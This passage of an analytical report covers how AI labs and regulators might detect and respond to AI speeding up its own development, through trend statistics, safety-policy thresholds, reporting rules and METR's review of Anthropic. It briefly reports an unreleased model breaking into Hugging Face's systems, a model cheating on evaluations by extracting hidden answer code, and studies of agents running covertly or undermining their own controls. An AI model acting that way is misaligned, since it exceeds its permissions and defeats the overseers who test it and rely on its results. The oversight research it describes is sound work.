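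These inputs are realistic for the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's September data, 13 reasoning models set records in 21 months, one every seven and a half weeks. Their scores are typically about 1.2 points off the trend line, but the interval for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to noise of about 2 points.

If the analyst fits a line to the new scores alone, the uncertainty of its slope is:

standard error of slope = noise / (spacing × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

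Here n is the number of scores and the spacing is in years. For four scores, the square root is √5, or 2.24, so the standard error is 2 / (1/6 × 2.24), or 5.4 points a year. The two slopes differ by 15.5 points a year, which is 2.9 standard errors.

| Scores since the bend | Months since the bend | Standard error, points a year | Slope difference in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
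| 2 | 4 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 6 | 12 | 2.9 | 5.4 | Over 99% |

The last column uses the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires a measured difference of about two standard errors. Three scores are too few to separate the slopes reliably, four are barely enough, and six are clearly enough.

Eight months at double the old pace produce as much progress as 16 months at the old pace. Those eight months are counted from when scores start rising faster, which is already months after research speeds up.

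A lab needs fewer scores to detect a larger acceleration. If the pace rises fivefold, two scores are enough, but if it rises by half, the lab needs about seven. Less noise also reduces the number needed. With noise of 1.2 points, the lab would detect a doubling after three scores.

Testing more often helps less than one might expect, because the precision of the slope estimate depends mainly on how much time the scores cover. Six monthly scores measure the slope nearly as well as four scores taken two months apart, and they arrive only two months earlier.

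### Uncertainty about the old trend and the break

The calculation above makes detection look easier than it would be for a real lab, because it assumes that the analyst knows the old slope, the amount of noise and the date of the bend.

The old slope comes from noisy scores too, and its standard error combines with that of the new one:

combined error = √(old error² + new error²)

With eight old scores at the same spacing, this makes little difference, and the slopes are still 2.7 standard errors apart after four new scores. With only four old scores, the gap falls to 2.0 standard errors, and the lab would need eight new scores instead of four for the same reliability, which would take until 16 months after the bend. A company that starts keeping an index just as its research speeds up has almost no old trend to compare with.

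An analyst can estimate the noise in the scores from a long, steady trend, but the new scores might scatter more, for instance because the benchmarks have become too easy. If the analyst estimates the noise from the new scores alone, the standard test requires a gap of 12.7 standard errors with three scores, 4.3 with four and 2.8 with six. Six scores would then still be enough, but four would not.

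An unknown break date creates two further problems. The first is that an analyst who tries many dates is more likely to find a bend by chance. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would carry an overall risk of 23%. To bring that back to 5%, the analyst would have to require a gap of about 2.6 standard errors at any one date. With four scores, this stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting the doubling from 82% to 62%. A fifth score raises it to 93%.

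Misdating the bend also distorts the estimated size of the change. If an analyst places the bend four months too early and fits a line through six scores, the first three of which still lie on the old trend, the new slope will on average come out at about 25 points a year instead of 31. A doubled pace then looks like a rise of 1.6 times, and a lab whose warning threshold is a doubling would wrongly conclude that the pace had not reached it.

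### Checking after every score

A lab can add up the evidence of an acceleration as each new model is scored and sound an alarm once the total is large enough, rather than waiting for a fixed number of scores. Statisticians call this sequential detection. They developed it largely for factories, where an inspector wants to stop a faulty machine quickly without stopping a good one too often.

The British statistician E. S. Page published the best-known method, the cumulative sum, in 1954. Applied to model scores, it adds up how far each score lies above the old trend line, after subtracting a small allowance for noise:

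new sum = max(0, old sum + excess over old line − allowance)

If the pace has not changed, the allowance keeps bringing the sum back towards zero. After a real acceleration, the sum rises, and the lab raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

In the worked example, the first three scores after a doubling will be about 2.6, 5.2 and 7.8 points above the old line. With an allowance of 1 point, the sum rises to 1.6, then 5.8, then 12.5. The lab chooses how large a sum to require:

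| Alarm threshold | Typical alarm after a real doubling | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | First score, after 2 months | About one a year |
| 3 points | Second score, after 4 months | About one every 3½ years |
| 8 points | Third score, after 6 months | About one every 56 years |

Each step down the table costs two months of delay and makes false alarms several times rarer. In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden proved a general limit on this trade-off. If false alarms must be rare, no method can achieve a worst-case average delay much shorter than:

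delay in scores ≈ ln(average number of scores between false alarms) / information per score

Page's method comes close to this limit. For a shift of fixed size, each score provides information equal to half the square of the ratio of the shift to the noise. If scores jumped by 2 points and stayed there, with noise of 2 points, each score would provide 0.5 units of information. Making false alarms ten times rarer would then delay detection by 4.6 scores, or about nine months. The added delay is shorter after a change of slope, because the excess keeps growing and each score provides more information than the one before.

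The right threshold depends on how the lab responds to an alarm. One false alarm a year does little harm if the lab first spends a week on interviews and a closer look at the experiment records, but the lab will want much stronger evidence if its response is to stop training.

The cumulative sum detects a change sooner than the slope test because it uses the height of the scores as well as their steepness. But one large jump can also set off the alarm, even if progress then continues at its old rate, so the lab still has to wait for later models to find out whether the pace has changed.

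Errors in the old line also build up. A line fitted to eight old scores is uncertain by about 3 points a year after the last of them. If a lab keeps comparing new models' scores with that line, the sum of the differences could grow even if the pace never changes.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic began tracking its pace this way with Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic placed the break at each of the three preceding models in turn. The new slope was 1.86 times the old one with the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 4.3 times with the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

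The scores are the same in both cases. If the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the new line can be as steep as needed to reach its score. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the new line also has to fit Opus 4.6, which was close to the old trend, so the slope is much lower. A slope fitted to two scores two months apart, with 2 points of noise in each, has a standard error of 17 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the steeper slope at 67.4 points a year, but with that error the true slope could be anywhere from about twice to more than six times the old one.

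Anthropic noted that the error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large and that it did not know whether the new slope would continue. It repeated the calculation without certain groups of benchmarks or models and found the ratio fairly stable, but a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could still raise or lower the model's score. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Any lab that relies on such an alarm should do the same, because the check shows how often the alarm would have been false.

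Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through eight earlier models. Under Page's method, subtracting an allowance of 1 point leaves a sum of 4.8, which would set off an alarm at a threshold of 3 points but not at 8. In April 2026, this one score was good reason to investigate but not enough evidence to conclude that the pace had changed.

People outside Anthropic disagreed about whether the jump was unusual. One converted the score to Epoch AI's scale and found that the model fell on that scale's usual trend, but the conversion was rough, and at least one other converted score did not match Epoch AI's own. Todd guessed that the two indexes differ because Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks, and thought those tasks matter more for AI speeding up its own development.

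More models narrowed the range. METR's autumn estimate of 1.9 times the old slope is close to the lower of Anthropic's two figures.

### Whether AI caused the change

Confirming a bend doesn't show that AI caused it. The pace nearly doubled at the 2024 bend, when AI was doing very little AI research. As late as February 2025, Claude was writing only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged.

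The most likely cause is the new training method behind reasoning models. The best breakpoint is in April 2024, and OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until September, but this gap may be because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet at the break. If scores actually jumped in September and then grew faster, such a fit would tend to make up for the jump by placing the break too early. In a later analysis that allows a jump, Epoch AI found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Scores on WeirdML V2 didn't accelerate, which also fits the training method being the cause, because general improvements in research should have raised scores there as well.

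Comparing labs can also help to identify the cause of a speedup. If one lab speeds up while the industry's best scores keep rising at their old rate, the lab may simply be catching up. Todd raised this possibility for Anthropic, whose models had been behind on Epoch AI's index. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3 points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record, but its score was almost exactly on the industry trend. Anthropic's models had gained 12.5 points in six and a half months, a rate of about 23 a year, with no visible change in the growth of the record scores. Catching up can explain fast growth only until a lab takes the lead, so Anthropic's scores after that point are better evidence of its own pace.

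The effect of extra computing power is harder to remove. Suppose that better software and more computing power each supply half of the 15.5 points a year, and that software gets three times as efficient every year. Tripling the computing power for training would then add about 7.8 points, and doubling it about 4.9. Training one model with twice the expected computing power would therefore explain most of Mythos Preview's 5.8 points. Todd noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it was about five times as large. METR later concluded that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster pace, but METR had a longer series of models and Anthropic's own compute figures.

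Anthropic concluded in April that AI had not doubled the company's pace, and gave four reasons. The people behind the advances it could identify told Anthropic that they had made them without much help from AI. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflected the work of earlier models, not what Mythos Preview would contribute. Staff surveys implied an overall speed-up of less than double. And when Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or that the model had carried out a plan specified by a person.

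The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret. They also cover only the gains Anthropic could identify, and AI could have sped up hundreds of small experiments without playing a visible part in any one advance. The second reason is about which model deserves the credit, so it does not rule out that AI contributed to the bend. Still, the conclusion is compatible with METR's later view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 and that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration.

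Google has given two accounts of its own progress that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it published *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety and security report on its new model. That month, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI was writing most of its production code. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

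In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors.

Both accounts could be true. AI can do a large share of the work while the pace stays the same, if it replaces work people would otherwise have done or if new advances are getting harder to find. The pace may also have changed after the October report. Google's index could not have shown by late November whether the pace had changed, even though the company had launched four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. If all four had set records, with 2 points of noise in each score, the standard error of the slope would still have been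 about 20 points a year.

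## Reporting cycles and the wording of thresholds

Even after analysts conclude that AI has doubled a lab's pace, the lab may have no duty to respond. Whether it does depends on the wording of its safety policy and of the law, and on when the next report is due. The invented lab took 41 days to report its finding and accept that it had to respond. Real policies can add months to those 41 days, or let a company act before the evidence is complete.

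### What counts as an acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. The company's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the old rate.
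- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement together. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

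OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Because this threshold is defined by uplift, OpenAI could check it without waiting for model scores. In September 2026, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern" (Fortune, 2026). This was a research goal, separate from the safety thresholds, although it sounds similar to the High level.

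The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator is an agent that is better at research than human scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that a similar improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

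The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives no number for its acceleration level, which is reached when AI speeds up progress substantially beyond its historical rate. Two analysts who agreed that progress was 1.5 times as fast could still disagree about whether Google had reached that level.

The responses differ as much as the thresholds. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic has not committed to a general pause. After crossing its threshold, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the models concerned. It will delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. A false alarm is less disruptive when the response is only a review, so it makes some sense that Anthropic's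 threshold is easier to cross.

### Expecting a speed-up or waiting to confirm it

The word "expect" lets Anthropic declare a doubling before any model score shows one. If its compute multipliers pointed to a doubled pace, it could treat the threshold as crossed months before it had tested the next models. But the policy does not specify how confident the company has to be. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and within days Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably already met it.

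OpenAI can confirm its lagging indicator only after the several months it specifies have passed. If "several" means three, a lab working at a steady fivefold pace makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in 15 months at the old rate. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, puts the figure at about three years' worth of progress, which would take about seven months at a fivefold pace.

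The wait matters more if research is still speeding up. In the earlier growth model, software progress reaches five times its old pace 15.2 months after onset. Three months of confirmation would push the response to 18.2 months, when the formula is about to break down. A lab that responded to the doubling, at 9.5 months, would have started almost nine months earlier. OpenAI's leading indicator could avoid this delay, but only if the company recognised such an agent in time.

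The LessWrong post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or explained how to compare releases. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had assessed. Without a definition, staff could spend weeks arguing over whether a new model counts as a new generation, and no outside evaluator would be able to settle it.

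Some of Anthropic's conditions add delay too. Suppose its index normally rose by 15 points a year but once rose by 20 a year over three model generations. A doubled pace would then be 40 points a year instead of 30, which the company would take longer to reach.

The condition about further acceleration may be the slowest to check. A lab whose pace doubled and then held steady might never meet it, and telling a steady pace from a rising one takes more months of scores. In July, Anthropic excluded a related case from its threshold, in which progress is much faster than it would be without AI but its overall rate is constant or slowing. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion is fair if the aim is to detect a runaway feedback loop, but it means AI could be doing most of the work of sustaining progress without the company crossing its threshold.

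Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July. A team that needs eight months of model scores to measure a change could see the definition revised before it finishes.

### When a company cannot rule it out

A company can act sooner if it treats a threshold as crossed until it has shown otherwise. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after more tests, reported that Astra met the threshold. By then, OpenAI had spent 25 days restricting where the model could run.

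This standard would be harder to apply to the pace of progress. In the earlier example, a lab gets a new score every two months, with 2 points of noise in each. Even if the first three scores after a suspected change lay exactly on the old trend, the lab could not rule out a doubling of the pace with 95% confidence. It would need a fourth score, eight months after the suspected change. If the lab had to assume the worst until then, it would stay on alert for all eight months even if the pace had not changed.

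### How often companies report

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The public may wait seven months to read about a finding made the day after that date, if the next report comes six months after the current one. In the accelerating case, the pace of software progress would rise in that time from 2 times its old level to 7.6 times.

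Anthropic's policy requires faster reporting in urgent cases. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so the company could spend months interpreting ambiguous evidence first.

When a report needs outside review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of giving it to its board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have normally approved the report by then, so the review usually comes too late to inform their decision, though it can still lead to a correction. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board considers the report.

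Frequent assessments can leave less time for thorough ones. Anthropic's original policy set a three-month cycle for comprehensive assessments. The company dropped it in October 2024 because staff were spending their time on frequent tests instead of more thorough ones and better methods. The new policy called for an assessment after six months of improvements to existing models, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Unlike a fixed schedule, the compute threshold triggers assessments sooner when research speeds up. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, but at double that pace it takes 3.8 months.

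OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the detailed framework at the time.

The wording of the *Preparedness Framework* may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the document after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

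### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main AI laws treat models that companies use only internally. It covers California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Regular reports on risk from internal use | Review of the company's safety framework | Reports of serious incidents |
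|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential summary every three months | Yearly | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Confidential summary every three months | Yearly | Within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | No fixed interval | Yearly | Required throughout a model's life |

Both states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also lets a company choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries if it notifies the state in writing.

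With quarterly summaries, a regulator would learn of a change an average of about six and a half weeks after it happened, and at most 13 weeks after, plus the time the company takes to notice the change and write it up. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it has nothing to disclose until the next summary.

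The incident deadlines are much shorter, but faster research is not in itself an incident. Kwon and Casper note that incident reports record failures and omit the normal operations that came before them. An employee might report an acceleration sooner. California protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. New York's law has no equivalent.

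Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. The texts of the rules largely support this, though each falls short in a different way.

The two state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and to describe how they assess the risk that the model will get around human oversight. But neither law defines "extensively", and neither requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving. The quarterly document summarizes risk assessments without the underlying data, and regulators have no independent way to check it.

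Under the EU code, companies must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. This could prompt updates sooner than a fixed schedule would, but the company decides whether a change is big enough to require one. The detailed reports are also due only when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for models kept inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of safety procedures.

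OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and EU rules, covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. It lists self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control of AI, but its risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as completing a software project or evading monitoring, and none refers to the pace of progress. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its EU code reports on its most capable models, and may leave a report unchanged if a more capable model is due within a month.

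The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill, would let the government request a developer's code, training data and models. Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know whom to ask. A company that kept its best models to itself might give officials no reason to ask it.

### How late published findings have been

The delay between a measurement and its publication varies widely:

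| Publication | Latest period or date covered | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of the work Claude leads | End of August 2026 | 17 September | 17 |
| OpenAI's figures on agent work | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September | About 22 |
| METR's industry-wide risk report | End of March 2026 | 19 May | 49 |
| METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 |

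METR took much longer than the two companies, but it had to gather and interpret evidence from other organisations. For an event on 1 February, the industry-wide report came out 107 days later.

For that report, the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had unusually good access for an outside group. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR concluded that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

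METR mainly asked whether agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. It thought it plausible that they could do so on a small scale, but not that they could hide a large operation from an active investigation. It did not aim to measure the speed of research. METR expected larger and more robust operations to become much more plausible within months, so its conclusions about the models of February and March could go out of date quickly.

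METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its release. Periodic assessments are probably also better for detecting an acceleration, because measuring a trend requires data from several models.

### The time and access that outside testers get

Most outside testers get far less time than METR had for that report. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long testers had before several releases. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch.

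A week may be enough to find out whether a model can do a particular dangerous task, but finding out whether the company's research has sped up takes longer. METR took eleven weeks to do this at Anthropic.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days for testing instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection to a model and reach its usage limit before they can finish large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies provide access voluntarily.

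Models that cheat also make it harder to use the time well. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of tasks the model could complete depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

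Some outside groups now get longer stays inside the companies. OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September.

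According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They may publicly explain the limits on their work, so readers can learn what they could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Neither project is designed to measure the speed of OpenAI's research.

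## Anthropic from October 2025 to November 2026

Only Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to follow an acceleration from the first change in its models' scores to a formal decision. It has issued risk reports, system cards and a share prospectus, and METR spent eleven weeks there studying its pace of progress. METR dates the change in scores to October 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November 2026 to declare that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a substantial cause.

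| Date | What happened | Months since the bend |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's scores begin to rise faster, by METR's later estimate | 0 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's risk report rates the risk from automated research as very low | 4 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview scores well above the old trend | 6 |
| May 2026 | METR criticises the survey evidence in the February report | 7 |
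| 15 July 2026 | Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold, METR later decides | 9 |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | 10 |
| Autumn 2026 | System cards for two new models put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and at about 1.7 | 11 or more |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold | 12.6 |
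| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its assessment | 12.7 |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic declares the threshold met | 12.9 |

The last column counts from 15 October 2025, but the bend could easily have come a few months earlier or later. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the industry's 2024 bend was 17 months wide.

### What Anthropic reported in February and August

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR later dated the start of a faster rise in Anthropic's scores to four months earlier. Nobody could have seen this in the index at the time, because Anthropic had released only two models since October that improved on its previous best, and the second, Opus 4.6, was close to the old trend.

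Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, most of which outsiders could not check. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. It thought the survey had too few respondents and its answers were too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because, since the model's release, it had tested the model and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

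METR made two criticisms that came up again in the later dispute. It said Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but had overlooked how much research might speed up before that point. It also asked for evidence that would serve as a leading indicator. METR made these comments about three months after the report, and in the meantime Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, which had an unusually high score.

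Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August covered the models the company had on 15 July. By then Anthropic was using leading indicators, and concluded from them that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that its models had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that they had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was now less confident that the factor was below 2, because its most concrete tests of research tasks no longer registered improvement.

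Anthropic's measures also gave conflicting results for its newest model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the AECI than the public model Mythos 5, or about five weeks of progress at the old pace. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That gap suggests a much bigger improvement, but it is hard to interpret because Mythos 5 had scored lower than the older Mythos Preview on the same test.

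Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. Its central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the acceleration as roughly 2 than as less than 2.

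Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. Someone reading the public version would have thought the company was still below its threshold, while a reader of the private version would have thought it unclear whether the company had reached it. The public learned of the difference 83 days later, when METR published its review.

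### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began its assessment on 12 August, two days before the risk report came out, and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which it used mostly to analyse data.

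The team drew on about 15 interviews, internal records and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It could also find out when most employees first got access to each model, whereas outsiders usually know only the release date, if the model has been released.

METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on the company's scores for them. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic ended that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

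One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and had declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised a company's redactions.

The evidence Anthropic redacted included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

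That is a plausible reason to keep a research method secret, but a less convincing one for a summary figure, since a competitor would learn little from knowing that an indicator stood at 1.97. Much of what METR saw probably falls between the two, and outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic kept the right parts secret.

### How much faster Anthropic was going

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 until then. It published several estimates:

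| Basis of the estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using the redacted evidence too | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the alternative analyses can fall outside it. An index such as the AECI has no natural unit, so analysts must assume how the difficulty of its tests is distributed. If they assume the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty, the newest models gain more points by passing them, and recent progress looks faster. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. More precise scores alone would therefore not show which analysis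 is right.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the main estimate exaggerates the acceleration.

The old pace is also uncertain. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. If so, some of the later growth was a recovery, and Anthropic would need more than double the average pace of that period to meet its threshold.

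All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can check the answer. METR does not know how far the figures apply to messier work.

### How much of it was due to AI

METR's staff guessed that AI supplied about 80% of the current acceleration, and METR calls the figure substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had cited no decisive evidence for the cause. Some of METR's reasons are redacted.

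Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 12-fold uplift that staff reported came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

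AI was still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The threshold requires double the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, or 2.4 times the old pace in this example. By this calculation, METR's central estimates put Anthropic somewhat short of its threshold.

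The calculation may be too strict. As easy ideas run out, Anthropic might now progress more slowly without AI than it used to, so it could meet this condition at a lower overall pace. METR's 80% is also too rough for the result to be conclusive. But the calculation helps explain why people who accept that the pace has doubled can still disagree about the threshold.

### Three versions of the prospectus

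Anthropic changed its account to investors twice in about two weeks. In its original filing on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and gave as its reasons its overall pace and the improvement it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

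The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because an expected doubling is enough under the policy. But Anthropic has not published which models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, so outsiders cannot test the forecast.

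The declaration also did not settle how Anthropic would respond. The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications. Its policy describes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to watch for security threats from staff and models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wasn't reading the prospectus could easily have missed it.

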